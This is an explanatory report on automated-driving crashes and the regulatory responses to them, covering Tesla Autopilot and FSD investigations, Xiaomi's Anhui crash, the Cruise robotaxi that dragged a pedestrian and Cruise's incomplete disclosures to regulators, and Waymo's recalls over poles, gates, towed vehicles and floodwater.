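In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck on a freeway in Culver City, California. The driver told investigators he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, with one hand on his knee and touching the wheel, according to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Similar crashes followed, and NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021. When it widened the investigation in June 2022, it had identified 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles, which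 injured 15 people and killed one.

All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intended Autopilot to be used. Restricting the system by road type might have prevented the two Florida crashes, but not these. Collision warnings sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and emergency braking activated in about half, so the cars often detected the obstacle, but too late. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) also reports that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. At 70 mph, a car travels at most 31 metres in that time, but it needs about 61 metres to stop under hard braking, not counting the driver's reaction time.

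The drivers had much more time to react than the software gave them. Where video existed, the scene ahead was visible for an average of 8 seconds. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. All 11 cars had recorded hands on the wheel, and nine had given no warning about inattention until the final minute. The drivers were meeting the monitoring system's requirements, but the system did not keep their attention on the road.

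NHTSA later examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half because the data were poor, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not relevant. That left 467, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In another 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered.

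For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could measure how long the hazard had been visible. The table adds the distance a car covers in that time at 70 mph. An alert driver at that speed needs about 108 metres to stop, given the reaction time and braking assumed above.

| Time hazard was visible | Crashes | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 313 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 156 to 313 m |
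| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 63 to 156 m |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | Less than 63 m |

In more than half of these cases, then, an attentive driver could have stopped with room to spare. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes a fatal July 2023 crash in Warrenton, Virginia, that closely resembles the two in Florida. A 2023 Model Y on Autopilot, travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic, hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer.

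These counts omit the occasions when a driver noticed the obstacle and braked, which may be far more numerous. Tesla also did not know of every crash, because its cars mostly sent crash data only after an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. The investigation is therefore much stronger evidence that this type of failure recurs than of how often it occurs.

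### The recall of December 2023

On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars that had Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall, a software update, was meant to make warnings more effective and show drivers more clearly which functions were on. It was aimed at driver inattention rather than at the system's late or missed detection of obstacles.

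NHTSA agreed that driver monitoring was the weak point. It called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems because Autopilot took over much of the driving but monitored the driver only weakly. Autosteer resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and resumed afterwards. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

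NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to examine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of repaired cars, none with reported injuries, and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily turn it off again. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems.

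The 20 crashes in about four months compare with 216 of the same three types that NHTSA counted in the year or so to August 2023, or about 70 per four months. The drop may not reflect an improvement in safety, because Tesla was still installing the update during the later four months, crash reports can arrive late, and the count does not account for mileage. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

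### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla also sells a more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives on city streets as well and has its own record of violations at red lights and stop signs. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust degrade camera images, so the company added software to detect this and warn the driver.

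That software has to recognise when its view is unreliable, as well as look for objects, because glare can hide a stopped car and leave no more detectable vehicles in the image than on an empty road. If it misses the problem, the car continues at the same speed and the driver has no reason to think that anything has changed. Radar gives a car some protection against this kind of failure.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By 18 March 2026 it had identified nine, including a fatal one in November 2023, and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also cites Tesla's responses, which included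 further crashes where the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency suspects that crashes went unreported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented consistent identification of them.

Tesla began work on better detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that a new way of processing camera data, which it called direct photon counting, eliminated glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case almost a year later, it did not know which cars had that update or when they had received it.

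The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how much time passes between detection, warning and handover. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA also demands all material connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive but does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. The distances and times NHTSA requested would be much better evidence.

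### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

The best-known Chinese case involved an SU7, a sedan from Xiaomi, an electronics company that had begun selling cars a year earlier. On the night of 29 March 2025, the car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui province with Xiaomi's highway driver assistance switched on. Roadworks had closed its side of the road, and barriers diverted traffic onto the opposite carriageway. The car, a standard version without lidar, hit a concrete barrier, and all three people inside died.

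Three days later, Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. At 22:44:24 the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. At 22:44:25 the driver took over, turned the wheel and pressed the brake partway. The car crashed between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h. The driver had roughly two to four seconds between the first warning and the impact, although the system had reminded the driver earlier in the trip to hold the wheel.

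At 116 km/h (32.2 m/s), a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would travel 48 metres before braking. Braking at 8 m/s² would take another 32.2² ÷ (2 × 8) = 65 metres, for a total of 113 metres. The car averaged about 29.6 m/s in the two to four seconds between the warning and the impact, so it was 59 to 118 metres from the barrier when the warning came. A driver with ordinary reactions could have stopped in time only if the interval was close to four seconds.

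Full automatic braking at the moment of the warning would have stopped the car in 65 metres. The car would have stopped short of the barrier in most of that range and hit it at about 35 km/h in the worst case. It actually slowed by only 19 km/h before impact and kept about 70% of its kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed.

The driver apparently took over quickly, within about a second, but still had too little distance left to avoid the crash. A Level 2 system need not guarantee any minimum warning, because the standard assumes that the driver is already watching. At night, however, a driver who had trusted the car to follow the road would first have to work out where the road now went. The timeline comes from Xiaomi and is given in whole seconds, so the crucial interval is uncertain by a factor of two.

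In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate in their advertising what driver assistance could do, and tightened its control over software updates. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, which included requirements to monitor whether drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The advertising and monitoring rules address drivers' expectations and behavior, but would not by themselves make a car detect a barrier sooner.

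### Whether the driver was responsible

Tesla responded to the Florida crashes by arguing that the driver remains responsible when using a Level 2 system. It told the NTSB that operational design domain limits did not apply to Autopilot, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", and that the system was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. Tesla has a point, because the SAE standard does not require a Level 2 system to enforce such limits. But the limits exist, and Tesla's manual described them.

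The NTSB replied that manufacturers should design for automation complacency. After Williston, it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers confine their systems to suitable roads and find better ways to measure drivers' attention. The other five responded, but Tesla had sent no official response by January 2020, when the NTSB published its findings on Delray Beach. In both crashes, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, with Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. For Delray Beach, it added Tesla's failure to restrict where the system worked.

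Later evidence favours the NTSB's view. NHTSA argued in 2022 that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. Tesla could reasonably say that the Williston driver had ignored repeated warnings, but most of the drivers who hit emergency vehicles had received none until the last minute. An attentive driver would still have prevented many of these crashes, so the drivers bear some responsibility, but Tesla had years of data on how people used Autopilot.

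After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would use its defect powers if a problem emerged. The NTSB listed that decision among the contributing factors in the Delray Beach crash. The recall that eventually resulted from those powers came in December 2023.

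## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside hit a woman in San Francisco. Its software alone determined how the car responded, whereas in the Tesla and Xiaomi crashes the makers could argue that a human should have been watching the road. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had run a driverless taxi service in the city since September 2021. The woman's injury was the first to a pedestrian involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving.

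A human driver in a Nissan hit the woman first, knocking her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

The fullest public account is Cruise's (2024) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators, and a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent on what the car did. Cruise commissioned both studies, and Exponent relied on the company's data. Much of the annex is blank, including most of its account of how the collision detector works and where the car may pull over. Cruise said on its website that the missing material was confidential business information. Outsiders therefore can't check many of Exponent's published conclusions.

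### Twelve seconds at Fifth and Market

The robotaxi and the Nissan had waited side by side at a red light, with the Nissan in the left lane. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds.

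| Seconds from robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She comes off the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software orders braking and a slight turn to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her; a front wheel runs over her 0.23 seconds later |
| 1.78 | 0 | Robotaxi stops |
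| 1.83 | 0 | Robotaxi starts to move again |
| 3.8 | 7.7 or less | Traction control reacts to her body resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | 7.7 or less | Mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Robotaxi stops for good |

### What the software predicted

The robotaxi's lidar first detected the woman 38 seconds before the car hit her. The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan hit her. It also tracked the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for the two became consistent with a collision.

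The planner did not use that information. It checked whether the woman or the Nissan was predicted to enter the robotaxi's path, and neither was. It could not account for the possibility that they might collide and that the impact might push one of them sideways. The robotaxi therefore kept accelerating for more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. Exponent listed this failure to anticipate as a contributing factor.

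### Whether a human could have stopped

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid the pedestrian completely. She landed in its lane at that moment, 6.55 metres ahead of the car. The braking command came half a second later and reduced the speed by only 0.5 mph before impact.

Exponent assumed that a human driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. A driver who noticed the Nissan's collision at once would have needed 3.1 to 4.2 seconds to stop but would have had only 2.9. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Glare, the windscreen pillar or surprise might have delayed the reaction further.

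The comparison slightly favors the robotaxi because it counts the whole braking time as warning time the driver needed, as the NTSB's estimate for Tempe appears to have done. By Exponent's figure, the driver had to start braking only 0.78 seconds before impact, which left 2.9 − 0.78 = 2.1 seconds to react. The quickest drivers in Exponent's range could just have braked in time, assuming brakes as responsive as the robotaxi's, but most could not have.

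Software can react much faster than that. Exponent still wrote that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.1 seconds, and Cruise redacted much of the braking analysis that might explain it. Cruise also dropped Exponent's "may" and stated that its car "unavoidably struck her". The published figures support the weaker claim that most human drivers would also have hit her. They also suggest that a car programmed to brake immediately when someone is hit in the next lane would have had time to stop.

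### How a frontal impact became a side impact

The software began to lose track of the woman within a second after the Nissan hit her. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi struck her. After that, it detected an unknown object and occupied space ahead, which was enough to trigger the late braking.

After the impact, classification mattered less than it had in Tempe, where each change of class erased Elaine Herzberg's tracking history. Cruise's collision software sorted objects into two groups, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for everything else. It treated everything in the second group as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, even if it could not identify the object. The software could therefore choose the response meant for a pedestrian without recognising the woman as one.

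The collision detector registered the impact with the pedestrian, then had to determine from the latest tracking data whether it had occurred at the front, rear, left or right of the car. By then she was lying face down close to the car, and the lidars that supplied this data could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

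Exponent identified this error as the root cause of what followed. A collision classified as frontal would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was. The software rated side impacts as less severe, so it triggered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before parking.

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it neither classified nor tracked them.

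### Why the car drove on

When the robotaxi first stopped, it was in the outermost lane, with only a bicycle lane between it and the kerb. This should have satisfied the rule, but the car's stored map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position as a valid stopping place and the car drove on to find another. Exponent called the map error a contributing factor. Based on its description, a correct map would probably have kept the car still, even though the software had misidentified the side of impact.

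An outermost lane stop is one way of reaching a minimal risk condition. After a scrape between two cars, moving to the edge of the road makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and may be hit from behind. However, this reasoning leaves out the danger of driving there. With a person under the car, that danger is far greater than the danger of staying in the lane.

If dragging someone were, say, 1,000 times as harmful as leaving the car in its lane until help arrives, moving would make sense only if the chance that someone was underneath were below one in 1,000. The chance would rarely be that low after a collision with a pedestrian, and the car is least able to estimate it just after the impact, when the person may be too low or too close for its sensors to detect.

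The rule would have been questionable even if the software had identified the impact correctly. The software had recorded that the side of the car had just hit something it treated as a person, and it still allowed the car to drive away. Someone hit by the side of a car can also fall in front of a rear wheel. Cruise redacted the criteria for these manoeuvres, so its reasons for accepting that risk are not public.

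No human had a realistic chance to intervene, because the first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. Cruise told California regulators that a remote assistant was connected at the time but the car had moved on its own. In notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one assistant described seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over.

A check for mechanical faults finally stopped the robotaxi. The pedestrian's leg was around the left rear wheel, which was turning at a different rate from the other three. As the difference accumulated, the software registered a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop, though it still had not identified a person under the car. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues that the car could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block before pulling over.

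Exponent's second comparison with a human is much less favourable to the robotaxi. An alert driver, it concluded, would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating. This does not depend on reaction times or stopping distances, and nothing in the published evidence counts against it. (The Nissan's driver, admittedly, stopped briefly and then fled.)

### What Cruise told its regulators

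At 3:45 the next morning, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an internal chat channel that the car had moved after its first stop, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before the company met its regulators that day. But its communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

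For the meetings, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. Wood played it from his home computer, and his internet connection faltered in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permits. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in any of the three, although a company lawyer had called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" while preparing for the NHTSA meeting. When city transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon, they asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it.

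The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Quinn Emanuel could not tell from Wood's computer whether this was true, but judged that he had probably played the full video or tried to. Cruise sent the video to NHTSA the same afternoon. NHTSA's order requires a description of what happened after a crash, but Cruise's first two written crash reports to the agency left out the dragging. Cruise added the dragging to the third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

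Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV was unlikely to have sent the video to NHTSA. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. There was some contrary evidence, as one employee recalled hearing that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators.

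Omitting the last seven seconds hid the most useful lesson of the crash, which was that the car followed a dangerous rule that regulators could have looked for in other companies' cars. In the incomplete account, the driverless car was only the second vehicle in a hit-and-run, so the obvious response was to catch the Nissan's driver. The two accounts differ only in the written description, so NHTSA's crash count would be the same for both.

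The delay also left Cruise to judge the risk alone. On 3 October its engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The DMV could not properly assess that decision until it learned from another government agency that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

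### The suspension, the recall and GM's exit

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise then paused driverless driving nationwide. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems, with a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary after the first stop. Vogt left the company, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its staff. In January 2024 it offered $75,000 to settle the utilities commission's claim that it had withheld information and misled the public.

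In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. In November it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, an admission that went further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise had not resumed its driverless taxi service by then, so the recalled software never had a real test in the conditions where it had failed.

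## Waymo robotaxis and poles, gates, a towed truck and floodwater, 2023–2026

Unlike Cruise's cars, Waymo's kept driving after each recall, so their later behaviour gives some evidence of whether the repairs worked. Four of the recalls followed incidents in which the cars hit a pickup truck on tow, a utility pole, or gates and chains across driveways, or drove into floodwater. None of these incidents injured anyone.

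A car can hit an obstacle because its software did not detect it, predicted its movement wrongly, or detected it and classified it as harmless. The repair depends on which of these happened. Better detection would not stop a car from hitting a pole that its software had already detected and classified as harmless.

According to NHTSA's recall numbers, Waymo had filed eight recalls by 20 November 2026. Besides these four, one concerned stopped school buses and another concerned freeway construction zones. The last two covered closed freeway lanes and officers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The number of vehicles in each recall is a poor measure of how serious the fault was. It rose from 444 in February 2024 to 3,791 in May 2026 mainly because the faulty software was on all of Waymo's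 driverless cars and the fleet grew.

### One towed truck and two robotaxis

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards along a center turn lane, with the pickup angled so that it stuck out into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo robotaxi approached from behind in that travel lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were gentle because the vehicles were moving in the same direction at similar speeds.

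In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo said its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed like the pickup. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned at a large angle, so it stayed to one side of the tow truck instead of following in the truck's tracks. Waymo did not disclose what motion the software expected. A trailer normally swings back into line behind the vehicle that pulls it, and software that expected this of the pickup would also have expected it to leave the robotaxi's lane.

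If that is what happened, the error resembles Uber's in Tempe, where the software seems to have given more weight to assumptions about a type of object than to the movement its sensors had measured.

The second collision illustrates a risk specific to fleets. Robotaxis with the same software will probably make the same mistake when they meet the same strange sight, whereas human drivers will often react differently from one another. The second car evidently had no useful warning from the first collision.

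Waymo called such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare". It began installing corrected software nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA five times before its safety board decided they warranted a recall.

The repair may have been narrow. In May 2024, four months after Waymo had finished installing it, someone in Phoenix filmed a robotaxi repeatedly leaving its lane while following a towed tree. NHTSA listed the video among other incidents in *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency asked how the software accounts for objects that normally stand still but are moving, such as those on a trailer. The video suggests that towed objects in general were still a problem, but it does not prove that the repair failed, because the earlier case involved a pickup towed at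 an angle.

### A utility pole with a low damage score

Late in the morning of 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger hit a wooden utility pole as it pulled over in a Phoenix alley. The weather was clear and the car was moving at 8 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the report Waymo sent to the agency. A tow truck had to remove the car.

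In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface.
- The perception system assigned the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
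- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo did not define "damage score", but the term evidently means an estimate of the harm that hitting an object would cause. Driving software needs such an estimate because roads are full of leaves, paper cups and plastic bags that a car can safely drive over. The perception system must have detected the pole to score it, so the car misjudged the pole rather than missing it. Because the mistake arose in perception, even a perfect planner would have been using the wrong score.

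A safety-engineering blog post, *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), asks how a low damage score for utility poles could have survived peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's other three conditions suggest a partial answer. Most poles stand behind a kerb, where the map keeps the car away from them, and many stand near other objects that the car avoids. So a car could assign poles the wrong score and still pass thousands of them without hitting one. Similarly, the post says the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble.

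This explains why ordinary road testing might not expose the fault, but it is a weaker reason for missing it in simulation, where engineers can remove the mapped road edge and check whether the car still avoids the pole. They can also check the damage scores directly against a list of objects that no car should hit.

### How a planner weighs a collision against a stop

Waymo does not publish the formula its planner uses, but invented numbers can show the principle. Suppose a robotaxi is pulling over and detects an object in its path. Its planner assigns every outcome a cost in dollars. Stopping short and finding another place costs $5, which covers the delay and a small risk of being rear-ended. The cost of driving on is the estimated damage multiplied by the 99% probability of hitting the object.

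| Object | Estimated damage | Expected cost of driving on | Cost of stopping | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | $0.10 | $0.10 | $5 | Drive on |
| Pole, realistic estimate | $10,000 | $9,900 | $5 | Stop |
| Pole, estimate far too low | $2 | $1.98 | $5 | Drive on |

In the last row, the planner sends the car into a pole despite a 99% probability that the pole is there. Raising that probability to 100% would add only two cents to the expected cost. The planner will keep choosing this path until the damage estimate rises above about $5 or something other than cost forbids it.

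A planner can reduce the harm from some bad estimates by accounting for what else the object might be. Suppose the software assigns a 99% probability to a light branch, which would cause $2 of damage, and a 1% probability to a pole, which would cause $10,000. The average damage is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about $102, so the car should stop. If the planner receives only the $2 figure for the most likely object, the car drives on.

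This caution would also make the car stop for a real branch whenever it estimated a 1% chance that the object was a pole. With these numbers, it could drive over the branch only if that chance were below about 1 in 3,300. Software that rarely reaches that level of confidence would stop constantly, which is the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that a detector faces.

Waymo's list of conditions implies that its cars treat a hard road edge in the map as a line they must not cross, whatever the damage scores of the objects beyond it. This limit still works when a damage score is wrong, but only if the edge is on the map.

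Waymo began updating the map on the day of the crash and the software eight days later, and every car had both updates by 6 June. Waymo told The Robot Report that the new software corrected the low damage score. The map update suits poles well because they don't move, but the software update matters more for any pole that the map still leaves unprotected.

### Gates, chains and barrier arms

NHTSA had begun investigating Waymo eight days before the pole crash. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked cars. By 23 May the agency had added nine more incidents, among them the pole crash. It knew of no injuries but wrote in its first information request that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

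Seven of the listed incidents were collisions with chains or gates between 4 December 2022 and 25 April 2024. Waymo later told NHTSA about nine more that happened between 28 February and 11 December 2024, bringing the total to 16 in about two years. Waymo gave these figures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which it filed on 12 May 2025 to recall 1,212 vehicles.

In the same filing, Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software either detected the barrier or reacted afterwards. The recall therefore covers at least two faults, and Waymo did not say how many collisions each one caused.

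A chain is hard to detect because it is thin. If a lidar's beams are a tenth of a degree apart vertically, they are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so a chain 1 centimetre thick can hang between them along much of its length. Software may discard the few points that do come back as noise. In one crash, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, a robotaxi turned left into a parking lot and hit a chain hanging across the entrance.

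A gate is easier to detect but harder to interpret, because it may have been open when Waymo mapped the driveway and may open again if the car waits. The software has to decide whether the gate is closed, whether it will open and whether the car has a reason to go through it. In its second request, NHTSA asked how Waymo detects gated properties and how it handles signs and barriers that have been moved since it mapped the area. The agency counted gates and chains on private property as traffic control devices when they serve to control traffic, so a robotaxi that drives through such a chain has disobeyed a traffic control device as well as hit an obstacle.

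Waymo wrote that it had identified the problem through its own safety processes before NHTSA began to investigate and was already updating its software. It released the version it considers the fix on 7 November 2024 and had installed it on every car by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened during this rollout, on 11 December, and the filing does not include the software version that car was running.

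Waymo said the new version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gave no rate. The claim may well be true, but the fix was incomplete. In July 2025 a robotaxi in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm at a parking lot, then moved forward and hit it at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy of that report. The car had probably detected the arm, since it stopped for it, and then either lost track of it or wrongly classified the way as clear.

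NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025, citing the pole and gate recalls and its own data analysis, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then the agency had collected 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Those totals include many incidents unrelated to gates.

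These collisions caused trivial harm, and some minor damage is inevitable for a company that drives millions of miles. NHTSA's remark about a competent driver raises a different concern. Hitting a plainly visible gate in good weather suggests a flaw in how the software interprets its surroundings, which could also cause collisions with things other than gates. The agency also noted that some of the incidents took place near pedestrians.

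### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

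Another empty robotaxi had already had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April, WSOC-TV reported. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) begins with the second incident.

According to Waymo's description of the defect, its cars "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads after detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane. The cars therefore detected the possible danger but failed to choose the right response. Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

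Stopping in a traffic lane is more dangerous at 40 mph than at 20 because the driver behind has less time to react, which may explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. A planner that weighs this risk would need stronger evidence of deep water before stopping on a fast road. Alternatively, engineers may have written a rule to slow down for water without specifying when to stop. Waymo's software can get such priorities wrong. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company partly blamed "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" for the fault behind its later construction-zone recall.

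Slowing down is often a sensible compromise when a vehicle is unsure about an object, because halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter and gives the sensors more time. It helps much less in a flood, where the main danger is the depth and current of the water. A camera or lidar can detect the water but may not show how deep it is, because the surface hides the road.

A small difference in depth can make a wet road lethal. A car with a mass of 2,000 kilograms and a floor area of 8 square metres displaces 0.8 cubic metres of water for every 10 centimetres the water rises above its floor, which supports about 800 kilograms. The car floats when the water is 25 centimetres above its floor, if little has leaked in, and its tyres lose much of their grip before that. A planner that relies on the most likely depth will therefore badly underestimate the danger whenever there is a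 modest chance of deeper water.

### Weather limits and the missing final remedy

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. This interim remedy applied to all 3,791 vehicles. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in early May. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required the company to submit an amended report.

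Nine days later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty robotaxi drove into a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before Waymo recovered it (Quartz, 2026). Footage showed one car in water almost up to its headlights (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

Waymo said the storm developed so quickly that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's other operational triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The explanation is plausible, but it also shows the weakness of the interim remedy. Weather limits can keep a car away from a predicted flood, but a car that meets an unpredicted one still depends on the same driving software that made the wrong choice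 in San Antonio.

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, also got stuck that day. Her robotaxi trip should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours because the car got stuck three times. The first time, it was trying to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot, according to the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). She told a local television station that the car got past one pool of water but did not slow as much as she expected before hitting the next, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

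Pulling over, which is meant to make a car safer, moved it to a worse place here, as in the Cruise crash. Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

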